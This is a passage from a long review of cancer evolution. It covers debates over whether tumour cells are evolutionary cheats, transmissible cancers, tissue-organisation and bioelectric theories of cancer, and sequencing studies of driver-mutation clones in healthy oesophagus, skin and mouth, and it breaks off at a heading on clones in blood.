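Inside an affected body, the mutants' share has risen by 49 percentage points, and a mutant cell has left 99 times as many descendants as an ordinary one. But every offspring grows from an egg and a sperm, and none of those carry the mutation, so it is absent from the next generation. In the equation, $\varepsilon$ is zero, which removes both terms for the soma. The germline terms are also zero because no germline cell has the mutation.

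So selection doesn't act against the mutation at the level of the organism either. Halving the number of offspring doesn't reduce how many inherit the mutation, because none of the missing offspring would have carried it. Gardner's letter quotes the comedian Norm Macdonald, who called it "a draw" if the cancer dies at the same moment as the patient.

The loss of offspring does affect other genes. Suppose the 50 affected animals are those that inherited a variant allowing such lineages to arise, and that they always pass it on. They produce 100 of the 300 offspring, so the variant falls from 50 per cent of the population to 33 per cent in one generation. Gardner accepts this, and agrees that cancer can drive the evolution of defences against it. But a variant that halved its carriers' offspring by weakening their hearts would decline just as fast without any cheating, so the decline doesn't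 show that cancer cells are cheats.

If the animals instead had no separate germline, and each offspring grew from a single cell taken at random from the parent's body, the affected animals would still leave 100 offspring, but half of these would start from a mutant cell.

| | Only germline cells leave heirs | Any cell can found an offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant share of all body cells in young parents | 0.5% | 0.5% |
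| Mutant share of all body cells at breeding | 25% | 25% |
| Effect of selection between bodies on the next generation | 0 | −0.17 points |
| Effect of selection within bodies on the next generation | 0 | +16.33 points |
| Mutant share of the next generation | 0% | 16.7% |

If the lineage had stayed at 1 per cent of each affected body, the lower fertility of those bodies would have cut the mutation's frequency from 0.5 per cent to 0.33 per cent in the next generation. Growth inside the body adds 16.33 percentage points. Selection between bodies and selection between cells within them now push the mutation's frequency in opposite directions, which is multilevel selection even by Gardner's strict standard.

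The mutants' success doesn't last, because the 50 mutant offspring carry the mutation in every cell and have no ordinary cells for it to displace. If each of them leaves two offspring and every other animal leaves four, the mutation falls to 9.1 per cent in the next generation and 4.8 per cent in the one after. Starting each body from a single cell therefore limits a cheating lineage even without a separate germline. To keep gaining, the lineage needs new bodies that start as a mixture of cells, or a way to enter bodies it did not found.

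In animals that reproduce by budding or splitting, such as *Hydra* and many flatworms, some body cells leave descendants in the next generation, so the dead-end argument applies only in part. The argument weakens gradually as more offspring grow from body cells. If one offspring in a thousand did, growth within bodies would add about 0.016 points in this example, compared with 16.33 if all of them did.

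### Cancers that outlive the body

In a few animals, living tumour cells pass from one individual to another. Dogs have a venereal tumour that spreads mainly through mating, and every case descends from one dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread a facial tumour by biting each other. A leukaemia-like disease of softshell clams spreads through seawater. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues report in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (2025) that a transmissible leukaemia in mussels can infect more than one host species.

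The dead-end premise is false for these lineages. The dog tumour has continued for thousands of years without passing through an egg or sperm. It also avoids the limit in the worked example, because it enters bodies that other cells founded and always has ordinary cells around it. Such a tumour spreads as long as each sick animal infects, on average, more than one other, even if the sick animals leave no offspring. Any advantage a tumour gains against the immune system can also pass to the next host, so the contest between the tumour and its hosts' defences can continue over many generations.

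Gardner had excluded transmissible cancers from the argument in 2015. On this view, a transmissible tumour is a separate parasitic individual, perhaps even a separate species, rather than a rebellion of the host's own tissues. This describes the tumour well in the hundredth Tasmanian devil to catch it, whose own cells did nothing unusual. It fits the first devil less well, because the tumour grew from that animal's own cells and may have looked like any other tumour until a bite carried some of it away. It would be odd if whether the cells had been rebelling depended on that later bite.

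Gardner offers a partial answer in a 2024 letter. Any cancer has a tiny chance of becoming transmissible, or of ending up in a laboratory that keeps its cells alive indefinitely, so the reproductive value of cancer cells is negligible but not zero. This seems right for ordinary tumours, since millions arise every year and biologists know of only a handful of transmissible lineages. Lean and Plutynski (2015), in *The evolution of failure*, likewise treat independence from the body as a matter of degree. Most cancer cells can't move between hosts or even grow in a dish, and researchers took decades to find a human line, HeLa, that would grow in culture indefinitely.

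### What counts as selection, and as cheating

Okasha judged the dead-end argument powerful but not decisive, partly because Gardner's theory deals only with genes, while biologists have applied multilevel selection more widely. Gardner replied in a letter that the 2015 paper had excluded cancer only "in the strict sense of the genetical theory".

Okasha also thought the argument proved too much. If growth in the soma isn't selection, the standard model of tumour development must be wrong, because it describes competition between mutant lineages in one patient. Most species die out without giving rise to another, so their organisms are dead ends too, and the same reasoning would imply that selection doesn't act on them. Yet it plainly does while the species lasts.

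Gardner gave the same answer to both points. Competition between lineages in a tumour is selection, and biologists can measure it, but it has no effect on the long-run total. In the worked example, the 49-point rise is therefore real selection with a weight of zero. This position is sensible, but in 2015 Gardner wrote that a tumour's growth "cannot correspond to selection" in the strict sense. Okasha pointed out the contradiction in a reply published eleven days after the letter.

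With that change, little disagreement over selection remains. Okasha agrees that in ordinary cancer, two levels do not contribute to a single evolutionary change. Instead, one process alters the cells of a body over years and another alters a species over many generations, though each can influence the other. Aktipis and Maley, leading supporters of the cheating view, also agree. In their 2025 essay with Laplane and colleagues, they accept that cancer is generally not multilevel selection in Gardner's sense.

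The remaining dispute is largely about how to define multilevel selection. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (2023) defines it as selection that operates on several levels at the same time, which covers cancer. Cancer doesn't meet Gardner's definition, which requires the levels to contribute to the same genetic change.

The word "cheat" has the same problem. Aktipis and colleagues measure a cell's advantage within the body, so the mutants in the worked example are cheaters in both columns of the table. If the advantage had to last beyond the body, they would be cheaters only in the right-hand column. Counting cells within one lifetime is more useful for a doctor, because a patient's tumour develops within one lifetime. The long-run measure is better for explaining why a species has its defences.

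Okasha's main defence of conflict between cells and organisms does depend on facts, and Gardner's letter doesn't address it. Okasha draws on Buss's theory of conflict between cell lineages during development. The earliest multicellular groups may have had no separate germline, so mutant lineages could have reached the next generation, as in the right-hand column of the table. If features such as an early germline evolved because they ended that conflict, then a tumour today is a recurrence of it. Okasha argues that the atavistic theory of cancer, in which cancer cells return to the behaviour of single-celled ancestors, would support the same conclusion.

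Both routes are conditional, as Okasha says, and the evidence for them is indirect. Laplane and colleagues note that many genes that suppress tumours date from the origin of multicellular life. That is consistent with a history of conflict, but also with the genes having first evolved to coordinate growth among cells that were not in conflict. Even if Buss was right, the theory explains where the body's restraints came from but doesn't show that an ordinary tumour leaves lasting descendants.

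### How much selection explains inside a tumour

In *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations* (2012), the philosopher Pierre-Luc Germain questioned whether natural selection explains much about what cancer cells are like. This is a different doubt, which would remain even if everybody agreed to count cell descendants within one lifetime. Germain accepts that selection happens in tumours, since some lineages thrive there while others die out.

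Germain uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between minimal and paradigm Darwinian populations. A minimal population has inherited differences that affect reproduction. A paradigm population can also gradually evolve complex new adaptations, such as eyes. This requires further features, such as reliable inheritance and reproductive success that depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Germain places cancer cells in the minimal group and finds them closer to normal body cells than most cancer researchers suggest.

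Tumours mutate a great deal, so selection has plenty of variation to act on. The least stable tumours also tend to be the most aggressive, which suggests that their cells still inherit enough from their parents for selection to work. A better reason to doubt that tumour cells evolve by selection is that in some cancers, including myeloid leukaemia, a small population of stem-like cells keeps the tumour going. Most of the other cells soon stop dividing, so they are evolutionary dead ends even within the patient's lifetime. Other cancers, such as melanoma, probably don't work this way. Luck matters too, and Lean and Plutynski, who otherwise defend the Darwinian view, concede that a tumour cell may live or die because of how far it happens to be from a blood vessel.

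Germain's other argument concerns the abilities that look most like adaptations. In Lean and Plutynski's summary, each example comes from one large change. Mutations in the gene for p53 let a cell avoid both programmed death and senescence. Loss of HLA proteins, which display samples of a cell's contents to the immune system, hides the cell from immune attack. A cell can become resistant to a drug by losing a single molecule that the drug needs. Selection explains why cells without working p53 become common, but not why one mutation disables two safeguards. That happens because both safeguards depend on p53 in healthy cells. Germain concludes that the wiring of the healthy cell is most of the explanation for these abilities.

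Lean and Plutynski reply that the size of a step doesn't determine whether something is an adaptation. Some butterflies, for example, evolved to mimic other species through one mutation with a large effect, followed by smaller ones. That is true, but Germain's claim was about complex adaptations, and a single loss isn't complex, even if it is useful.

Their stronger point is that a cancer needs several of these changes together. Suppose a second mutation strikes a given cell about once in a million years. A single cell with the first mutation would almost never acquire the second, but in a clone of a million such cells, one would acquire it about once a year. If the first mutation helps its lineage grow, selection makes the combination likely, and the wiring of healthy cells can't explain that. Germain's argument therefore works for each ability separately, but less well for the whole set.

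Lean and Plutynski also argue that Germain looks only at single cells, when selection may act on whole tumours. Some tumours are better than others at seeding new tumours, and a mixed tumour may do this better than a uniform one. The tumour's non-cancerous cells contribute too. In one experiment, human prostate cancer cells grew into tumours 500 times as large when researchers mixed them with fibroblasts from a cancer instead of a normal prostate. The experiment shows how much a tumour's growth depends on the non-cancerous cells around it, but it doesn't show that tumours with more helpful cells have seeded more new tumours.

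A reviewer of Lean and Plutynski's paper similarly objected that even if a trait helps a tumour to spread, it may have become common only because it helped single cells. They answered in a footnote that a trait counts as selected at a level if it now promotes survival and reproduction at that level. This definition makes selection between tumours easy to find, but it leaves open whether such selection has changed anything.

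The 2025 essay, which Plutynski also helped write, treats the question as unsettled. In a classic experiment, Isaiah Fidler and Margaret Kripke injected mice with melanoma cells, grew new cell lines from the resulting metastases and injected those into other mice. They found that the ability to form metastases was partly heritable. But nobody knows how closely a metastasis resembles the one that seeded it, or whether metastases go through enough generations in a patient's lifetime for selection to produce adaptations.

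Laplane and colleagues propose using the family tree of a patient's cancer cells to test whether metastases mostly seed other metastases. If they do, the metastases should sit together on one branch, whereas metastases that all came directly from the original tumour should be scattered over many branches. Studies have tended to find them on one branch. This is some evidence that metastases seed each other, but the same pattern would appear if a single lineage in the original tumour had gained the ability to spread and had seeded every metastasis itself.

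## The view that cancer is a failure of signals and tissue structure

The arguments about cheating and selection focus on a mutant cell and what its lineage gains. A smaller group of researchers thinks cancer usually begins when the signals between cells and the tissue structures that restrain them break down. If they are right, a cancer cell may be behaving as most cells would in a tissue that no longer controls them, and repairing the tissue might make the cell cooperate again.

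### Cancer as a fault in tissue organisation

Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, biologists at Tufts University, have argued since 1999 that most cancer research rests on a mistaken theory. This standard account, the somatic mutation theory, holds that mutations make one cell multiply out of control. Sonnenschein and Soto (2020), in *Over a century of cancer research*, compare it with their own tissue organisation field theory, which makes two main claims.

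One is about what a cell does when nothing acts on it. Biologists usually assume that an animal cell rests until something such as a growth factor makes it divide. Sonnenschein and Soto argue that all cells divide and move by default, as bacteria do, and that the surrounding tissue holds them back. This is hard to test because the chain of signals from growth factors to RB ends by releasing a brake on division, which fits either view.

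The other claim is that cancer starts in a tissue, not in a single cell. An organ's lining and the supporting tissue beneath it, the stroma, constantly exchange signals that shape both. If a carcinogen disrupts this exchange, the restraints on cells weaken and they go back to dividing and moving. Sonnenschein and Soto regard the mutations in tumours as by-products that don't cause the cancer.

They support this with an experiment in which they exposed the lining and stroma of rat mammary glands to a carcinogen separately, then recombined the tissues. Lining cells that had never been exposed to the carcinogen became cancerous when they grew in treated stroma. This counts against the simplest mutation theory, in which the carcinogen has to mutate the cell that founds the cancer. But the carcinogen could have mutated cells in the stroma, which then sent abnormal signals to the lining, so mutations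 may still have started the process.

### Tumour cells in mouse embryos

If the fault is in the tissue, healthy tissue should be able to turn cancer cells back into normal ones. The best-known test used teratocarcinoma, a tumour of germ cells that mixes mature tissues with embryo-like stem cells. In 1975 Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee injected stem cells from a mouse teratocarcinoma into blastocysts, embryos only a few days old, and used genetic markers to trace the tumour cells' descendants. Kim (2020) reports in *Cellular reprogramming to model and study epigenetic alterations in cancer* that the injected cells contributed to many unrelated tissues, stopped multiplying out of control and turned on genes that had been silent in the tumour.

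Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer*, treat such reversals as a central anomaly for the genetic view, but they also note that the tumour cells came from normal embryos that researchers had implanted in the testes of mice. The injected cells had a normal set of chromosomes and may never have had a driver mutation. The experiment is good evidence that the wrong location can start this kind of tumour and that the right one can restrain it, but much weaker evidence about cancers that do have driver mutations.

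Even teratocarcinoma cells did not revert completely. Papaioannou's 1993 review of this work, *Ontogeny, pathology, oncology*, reports that the tumour cells usually made only small, patchy contributions to the mice, many of which also developed tumours. Normal embryonic stem cells rarely cause tumours when researchers inject them in the same way.

Researchers ran a harder test in the early 2000s by moving nuclei from mouse melanoma cells into eggs without nuclei. This resets much of a cell's gene activity but leaves its mutations in place. They took stem cells from the resulting embryos, which could form many kinds of tissue, and injected them into normal blastocysts to produce mice partly descended from the melanoma. Kim reports that these mice developed multiple melanomas, more often than mice of the strain the cancer came from, and that a third of them also developed a muscle cancer. With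 nuclei from medulloblastoma, a childhood brain cancer, embryos looked normal for about a week and then died as the nervous system was forming. An embryo can apparently suppress the effects of a cancer's mutations for a while, but they return once the cells specialise.

### Tumours around inert implants

Inert material implanted under the skin of a rat or mouse can cause tumours, although it contains no carcinogen. In 1973 Richard Karp and colleagues implanted filters with different pore sizes in mice. As Bukkuri and Adler (2024) recount in *Of criminals and cancer*, filters with pores smaller than 0.22 micrometres strongly promoted tumours, while those with pores larger than 0.45 micrometres caused none. Karp and colleagues suspected that the filters caused tumours by disrupting communication between cells.

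The pore sizes make a chemical explanation unlikely, and the result fits the tissue theory well. But an implant that isn't a carcinogen can still damage DNA by keeping a tissue inflamed for months. Huang and colleagues list inflammation among the causes of genetic damage. In 1973 nobody could sequence the tumours' DNA to check for this damage.

### Levin's account and the tadpole experiments

The biologist Michael Levin attributes cancer to a failure in the electrical and chemical signals that connect cells. Every cell maintains a voltage across its membrane by moving ions in and out. Nerve cells use rapid changes in this voltage, but other cells have slower changes, which help guide growth in an embryo.

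Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, argue that a tissue's network of signals stores the normal form of an organ, and that the cells act together to restore that form after damage. They describe the form as a goal, in roughly the sense that a thermostat has a goal temperature. In cancer, cells disconnect from the network. Their goals then shrink to those of a single cell, such as feeding and dividing, and they treat the rest of the body as their surroundings. Moreddu and Levin think today's computers can't break down this way, because their parts have no significant goals of their own.

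Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tested part of this account in frogs. They injected RNA for an oncogene into one cell of a 16-cell embryo. Up to half of embryos that receive such oncogenes grow tumour-like structures, which are disorganised, acidic and short of oxygen. In some embryos they also injected a distant cell with RNA for an ion channel that makes a cell's interior more negative. In others they produced a similar change by adding chloride to the water. Across three oncogenes, the share of embryos with tumour-like structures fell by 29 to 40 per cent. Embryos without these structures still had abundant oncogene protein, so the treatment had not worked by removing it.

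Voltage changes can also start abnormal growth. Chernet and Levin describe earlier experiments in which making one group of cells less negative caused pigment cells elsewhere in the tadpole to multiply, change shape and invade blood vessels, without any carcinogen or DNA damage. *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* reports that Levin's laboratory later used light-sensitive ion channels to remove tumour-like structures that had already formed.

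These results show that distant, healthy cells can affect whether an oncogene produces a growth. They are weaker evidence for stored goals. Chernet and Levin trace the suppression to butyrate, a small molecule that gut bacteria probably supply and that changes which genes are active. Such a pathway could work without a stored plan of the organ. Most of the tumour-like structures also formed despite the treatment. Injected RNA doesn't become part of the genome, so the experiment can't show whether a voltage change would restrain a permanent mutation for years.

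A less negative voltage does not always produce tumours either, and its effect seems to depend on which cells have it. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives the resting voltage of normal human breast cells as −60 millivolts and that of breast cancer cells as −13. But when researchers made areas of a cut flatworm less negative, the worm grew extra heads and no tumours, according to *The Bioelectric Code*.

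### Cancer as corrupted signalling

Cells can also stay connected and send false signals. Bukkuri and Adler (2021), in *Viewing Cancer Through the Lens of Corruption*, compare tumour cells to people who pay small bribes and make large profits, because the cells gain many resources by sending signals that take few resources to make. Under their definition of deception, which comes from research on animals, a signal is deceptive if it is false, the receiver responds as would be appropriate if it were true, and the response benefits the sender. The sender doesn't need to intend anything. The kidney cancers that release VEGF even when they have plenty of oxygen fit this definition, since blood vessels respond as if the cells lacked it.

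Bukkuri and Adler also ask what normally keeps signals honest. A well-fed nestling gains little from more food, so it has little reason to beg loudly. Similarly, checkpoints limit how fast a healthy cell can divide, so the cell gains nothing by obtaining extra growth factor. A mutation that disables the checkpoints lets the cell benefit from sending false signals. Such deception is still cheating, since the deceiver gains an advantage, but it helps explain why healthy cells, responding correctly to false information, do so much of a tumour's work.

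Their 2024 paper borrows from criminology the idea that social ties discourage crime. It describes a simulated network of 1,000 cells, 10 per cent of them cancerous at the start, with an average of four neighbours each. Every cancer cell has a deviance score, $v$, between 0 and 1. In each round, a cell mutates with a probability of 0.1, which turns a normal cell cancerous or adds 0.3 to a cancer cell's score. Otherwise it may interact with a random neighbour. A cancer cell and a normal cell interact with probability

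$$e^{-2v}-0.1$$

This is 90 per cent for the least deviant cancer cells and 3.5 per cent for the most deviant. If they interact, the cancer cell may die and be replaced by a normal cell, or it may turn its neighbour cancerous. If neither happens, the cancer cell's deviance halves.

The cancer cells stayed in check when the mutation probability was 0.05 or the average number of neighbours was six, but spread when the probability was 0.15 or the average was two. The same pattern held in 2,560 runs with other settings. Bukkuri and Adler conclude that mutations and social ties both matter.

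Much of this result follows from the model's assumption that contact with normal cells kills cancer cells or makes them less deviant. Some of it may also come from how the network is built. If links are placed at random and cells have two neighbours on average, about 13 per cent of cells have none. These isolated cells turn cancerous sooner or later, and nothing can reverse it. With an average of six neighbours, only about 0.2 per cent of cells are isolated. Cancer cells in the model also can never become fully normal, so a place in the network becomes normal again only if the cancer cell there dies. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether better communication could replace killing cancer cells.

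### Cancer as a return to an earlier way of life

The atavistic theory, which Okasha mentioned as possible support for the cheating view, also explains cancer as the body losing control of its cells. Alvarez and Clairambault (2024), in *Phenotype divergence and cooperation in isogenic multicellularity and in cancer*, favour a version in which tumours resemble early, loosely organised animals more than single cells. They cite findings that cancers silence genes that arose with multicellular life. But many of the genes that restrain cells arose then, so a cancer that loses those restraints will look more ancient whatever caused the loss. Alvarez and Clairambault accept that the theory doesn't explain how cancer starts.

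Genes turn one another on and off, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this network settles into stable patterns of activity, which correspond to cell types. Mathematical models of such networks have many more stable patterns than a healthy body uses. Huang and colleagues propose that cancer cells have entered unused patterns, some left over from distant ancestors, and that stress or chance could push a cell into one without any mutation.

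### The reply from cancer genetics

The same mutations recur in many cancer patients. KRAS, a form of the RAS protein, is a chain of nearly 190 amino acids, but the great majority of its mutations in cancer change the amino acid at one of the same three positions. If mutations were only a by-product of disordered tissue, they should be scattered fairly widely across the genome.

Inherited syndromes such as Li-Fraumeni are harder still for the tissue theory, because the mutation comes first. Sonnenschein and Soto answer that such cases make up less than 2 per cent of cancers, and that every cell in the affected tissue carries the mutation, so the whole tissue is abnormal. Their answer doesn't explain why tumours start where they do. Children who inherit one faulty copy of the gene for RB often develop tumours of the retina. In nearly all of these tumours, the cells have lost the working copy,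 while the surrounding retina still has it.

Drugs aimed at a single mutation provide the most direct test. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two genes fuse and produce an overactive enzyme, BCR-ABL. Imatinib blocks this enzyme, and most patients now live for many years with a disease that used to be fatal. When the drug stops working, the leukaemia cells often have a new mutation in BCR-ABL that prevents imatinib from blocking it. Neither the drug's success nor this resistance makes sense if BCR-ABL does not help cause the disease. Huang and colleagues accept that the resistance arises through Darwinian selection, but doubt that selection could produce all the complex traits of a tumour.

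The critics have good evidence against the claim that every cancer needs a driver mutation, because some tumours, including certain ependymomas of the brain and spinal cord, have few or no recurrent mutations. Driver mutations are also common in healthy tissue. Sonnenschein and Soto infer that mutations are neither necessary nor sufficient for cancer. They are probably right, but mutations could still cause most cancers, as smoking causes most lung cancers without being necessary or sufficient.

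Soto and Sonnenschein have since moved somewhat closer to the geneticists' view. In 2020 they called mutations irrelevant. In their 2025 paper with Huang, they concede that a mutation can alter the gene network and make it easier for a cell to enter a cancerous state, and that mutations can cause cancer in this "convoluted sense".

Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, describe a way to combine the two views, in which the state of the tissue determines whether a mutation can spread. Many growth pathways also activate their own inhibitors, so an oncogene may give a cell no net advantage until something else changes. This fits easily with the cheating view, since a cheater's advantage always depends on its neighbours.

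### Whether restored signals could restore cooperation

Each of these views makes predictions that don't follow from the idea that cancer cells are cheaters.

| View | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Tissue organisation field theory | Disrupted tissue can turn many cells cancerous at once, with no mutant founder |
| Levin's account | Changing the voltage of healthy cells can stop a distant tumour while its oncogene stays active |
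| Corrupted signalling | At the same mutation rate, cells with fewer connections to healthy neighbours become cancerous more often |
| Return to earlier behaviour | Tumours with different mutations converge on similar, ancient patterns of gene activity |

Most importantly, this view implies that restoring the right signals could make cancer cells cooperate again without killing them. The cheating view doesn't rule this out, because a cell is a cheater only while it breaks the rules. But it gives little reason to expect the approach to work on a lineage whose mutations stop it from responding to those signals.

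Some human cancers revert. Neuroblastoma, a childhood tumour of immature nerve cells, sometimes matures into ordinary nerve cells that no longer divide, perhaps because of signals from the supporting cells around them. The vitamin A treatment for acute promyelocytic leukaemia also works by making cancer cells mature, but it depends on a particular genetic fault, so it also fits a genetic explanation of cancer. Huang and colleagues concede that treatments of this kind have had limited success elsewhere and that spontaneous remission is extremely rare. They attribute this to how hard it is for a cell to leave a stable cancerous state.

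A cell that behaves normally again but keeps its driver mutations can relapse if the signals fade, as the mice with melanoma-derived cells suggest. Selection would add to this risk. If one cell in a reformed tumour stopped responding to the restored signals, its descendants would outgrow the rest, much as resistant cells do under imatinib. Bukkuri and Adler propose sorting cancers by how readily they respond to neighbouring cells. Doctors would try to reverse the responsive cancers, perhaps including ependymomas, and kill those that depend mainly on their own mutations, such as chronic myeloid leukaemia.

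## Mutant clones in healthy human tissue

Mutations that drive cancer are common in healthy people, and Sonnenschein and Soto use this as an argument against the genetic view of cancer. Sequencing over the past dozen years has shown that by middle age, cells with these mutations can make up most of the lining of the oesophagus in someone with no sign of disease. Outgrowing the neighbouring cells is therefore not enough to make a cancer. Either the body holds such cells back, or they still lack something that cancer cells have.

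### How researchers detect clones and selection

A piece of tissue contains DNA from many thousands of cells, so a mutation in only a few of them is hard to tell from a sequencing error. Researchers can cut the tissue into samples small enough for a single clone to make up a noticeable share of the cells, then read the same genes hundreds of times. Software estimates the error rate at each position and reports a mutation only where the share of reads that differ from the normal sequence exceeds that rate. A mutation usually affects one of a cell's two copies of a gene, so if 3 per cent of the reads have it, about 6 per cent of the cells do. Multiplying the share of cells by the area of the sample gives the size of the clone.

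Some lineages expand by luck, so finding a clone doesn't show that its mutation helped it. To test for selection, researchers use silent mutations, which change a gene's DNA but not the protein it encodes. Selection mostly ignores these, so their number indicates how many mutations of other kinds chance alone would produce. The measure is called dN/dS:

$$\omega = \frac{\text{protein-changing mutations found}}{\text{protein-changing mutations expected from the silent ones}}$$

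Suppose chance would produce three protein-changing mutations in a gene for every silent one, and researchers find 20 silent and 600 protein-changing mutations. Chance alone would account for 60 of the protein-changing mutations, so $\omega$ is 10. About 540 of the 600, or 90 per cent, are there because of selection. In general, the selected share is $1 - 1/\omega$. A ratio of 1 indicates no selection, and a ratio below 1 means that selection has removed some of the mutations.

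Some DNA letters mutate more often than others, and the expected number of mutations has to account for this. *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* (Martincorena, Raine and colleagues, 2017) uses a model with 192 separate mutation rates, which depend on the letter that changes, the letters beside it and the strand of DNA. In normal tissue, the ratio measures how much more likely a protein-changing mutation is than a silent one to reach a detectable clone size. This is good evidence of the advantage a cheater must have, but it applies to a gene, not to any one clone. Even with a ratio of 10, about one mutant clone in ten would have reached a detectable size anyway.

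### The oesophagus

The most striking results came from the oesophagus, which gets none of the sunlight that damages skin. In *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018) took tissue from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75, none with a known disease of the oesophagus. They peeled off the lining and cut it into a grid of 844 samples of two square millimetres each. They sequenced 74 cancer genes in every sample, reading a typical position about 870 times. The researchers could trace a clone from one sample to the next because the samples were adjacent.

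Cells from donors in their twenties had at least several hundred mutations each, and cells from the oldest donors had more than 2,000. Fourteen of the 74 genes were under positive selection. Across all 74, mutations that cut a protein short were 8.6 times as common as expected without selection, and those that swapped one amino acid were 2.2 times as common, so selection accounted for about 88 and 55 per cent of them. The researchers estimated that about 17 square centimetres of healthy lining contained 3,915 driver mutations, about as many as others had found by sequencing more than 1,000 cancers.

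*NOTCH1*, which encodes a receptor that helps the cells of this tissue mature, had the most mutations. In the middle-aged and elderly donors, *NOTCH1* mutations affected 12 to 80 per cent of cells and *TP53* mutations 2 to 37 per cent. In the three donors under 40, *NOTCH1* mutations affected only 1 to 6 per cent. The clones ranged in area from 0.01 to more than 8 square millimetres. Even so, the researchers saw no lesions in any sample, and neighbouring tissue looked normal under the microscope.

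Nine people are too few to show what is typical, and the highest *TP53* figures come from the oldest donor alone. But *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019) reports that an independent group led by Akira Yokoyama and Seishi Ogawa found similar results in 139 people, some of them cancer patients. *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer*, a review that also covers this work, reports that the clones begin to appear in early childhood and expand faster in people who drink alcohol.

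### Skin, mouth and other organs

The same laboratory had already found clones of this kind in skin. *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations* (Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues, 2015) examined 234 small eyelid biopsies from four people aged 55 to 73 who had surgery for drooping lids. Between 18 and 32 per cent of the cells had a driver mutation. Sun-exposed skin has about ten times as many mutations per cell as the oesophagus, yet drivers have spread less widely in it. The share of a tissue that mutants occupy therefore depends heavily on the strength of selection as well as on the mutation rate.

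The largest clones in the eyelids tended to have mutations in *FGFR3*. They averaged 0.69 square millimetres, compared with 0.15 for clones with only silent mutations. The same *FGFR3* mutations occur in about 40 per cent of seborrhoeic keratoses, common skin growths that never become malignant, so the mutations that spread furthest in normal skin were associated with a harmless growth.

These studies covered few people because cutting up tissue is slow and requires surgery or a dead donor. *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems. Its method reads the two strands of each DNA molecule separately. A real mutation appears on both strands, while an error usually appears on only one, which keeps the error rate below five per billion letters. The researchers could therefore trust a mutation seen in a single molecule and work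 with a mixture of cells. They sequenced cheek swabs that 1,042 people aged 21 to 91 had taken themselves and mailed in.

The swabs yielded 46 genes under positive selection and more than 62,000 driver mutations, about four times as many as an earlier analysis found in some 7,500 cancers. Among people aged 65 to 85, around 10 per cent of cheek cells had a *NOTCH1* driver mutation and 3 per cent had one in *TP53*. A year of ageing added about as many mutations as smoking a pack a day for 2.8 years. Smokers also had more *NOTCH1* clones than their extra mutations would explain, which suggests that smoking affects which cells spread as well as how often they mutate. The evidence for this is only a correlation so far.

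The share of tissue that mutants occupy varies widely among other organs. In middle age, about 1% of colon crypts have a driver mutation, compared with more than half of the glands in the lining of the womb. Yet colon cancer is more common than cancer of the womb lining, so this share is a poor predictor of cancer risk. Researchers are now searching more organs and the rest of the genome. *Somatic evolution following cancer treatment in normal tissue* covers 16 kinds of normal tissue from 22 people who had metastatic cancer, including the pituitary, spleen and thyroid, which nobody had sequenced this deeply before. In October 2026, a team led by the Mayo Clinic published a study that used more than 90 trillion letters of sequence from noncancerous tissue. According to OncLive's *Large-Scale Study Advances Detection of DNA Mutations Across the Human Genome* (2026), the study's main contribution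 is to show how to detect many kinds of mutation across the whole genome.

### The NOTCH1 puzzle

In five of the six older donors, 30 to 80 per cent of healthy cells in the lining of the oesophagus had a *NOTCH1* mutation. If squamous cancers of the oesophagus started in cells picked at random from such a lining, 30 to 80 per cent of them should have the mutation too, but only about 10 per cent do. Researchers had assumed that the mutation helps to cause these cancers because it is found in some of them.

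A simple calculation compares the risk for the two kinds of cell. If mutant cells make up a share $p$ of the normal tissue and a share $q$ of cancers have the mutation, then a mutant cell's chance of founding a cancer, relative to that of a cell without the mutation, is

$$R = \frac{q/p}{(1-q)/(1-p)}$$

| Tissue and gene | Share of normal cells ($p$) | Share of cancers ($q$) | Relative risk ($R$) |
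|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus, *NOTCH1* | 30–80% | about 10% | 0.03–0.26 |
| Mouth, *NOTCH1* | about 10% | 16% | 1.7 |
| Eyelid skin, *NOTCH1* | about 20% | 60% | 6 |
| Oesophagus, *TP53* | 5–10% | over 90% | over 80 |
| Mouth, *TP53* | about 3% | 69% | about 70 |

These figures are rough because the healthy tissue and the cancers came from different people, and the cancer data in the two mouth rows include other head and neck cancers. A tumour can also acquire a mutation after it has started, which would make $R$ too high. That could explain part of the result for *TP53*, but it makes the low figure for *NOTCH1* in the oesophagus more puzzling. A tumour that started from a *NOTCH1* mutant cell would normally keep the mutation, so at most about 10 per cent of these cancers started that way.

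In the oesophagus, a *NOTCH1* mutation seems to make a cell more likely to take over the tissue but less likely to become a cancer. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Mutant cells colonise our tissues over our lifetime*, which announced the result, raised the possibility that the mutation protects against cancer, and later experiments in mice tested this. In the mouth the mutation seems to make little difference, and in skin it may increase the risk of cancer, though tumours there may just acquire it later.

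This complicates the search for cancer genes, because a mutation that is common in normal tissue will turn up in many cancers even if it did nothing to cause them. *NOTCH1* mutations help cells outgrow their neighbours and occur repeatedly in cancers, so they count as driver mutations, but they may drive only the harmless expansion. *The dynamics of mutational selection in cutaneous squamous carcinogenesis* reports a recent experiment that supports this distinction. Researchers gave 20 mice regular doses of ultraviolet light and sequenced both their tumours and their normal skin. Mutations in the mouse version of *TP53* were under selection in both. Other mutations that are common in human skin cancers spread in the normal skin but apparently gave no advantage inside the tumours.

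### Clones in blood

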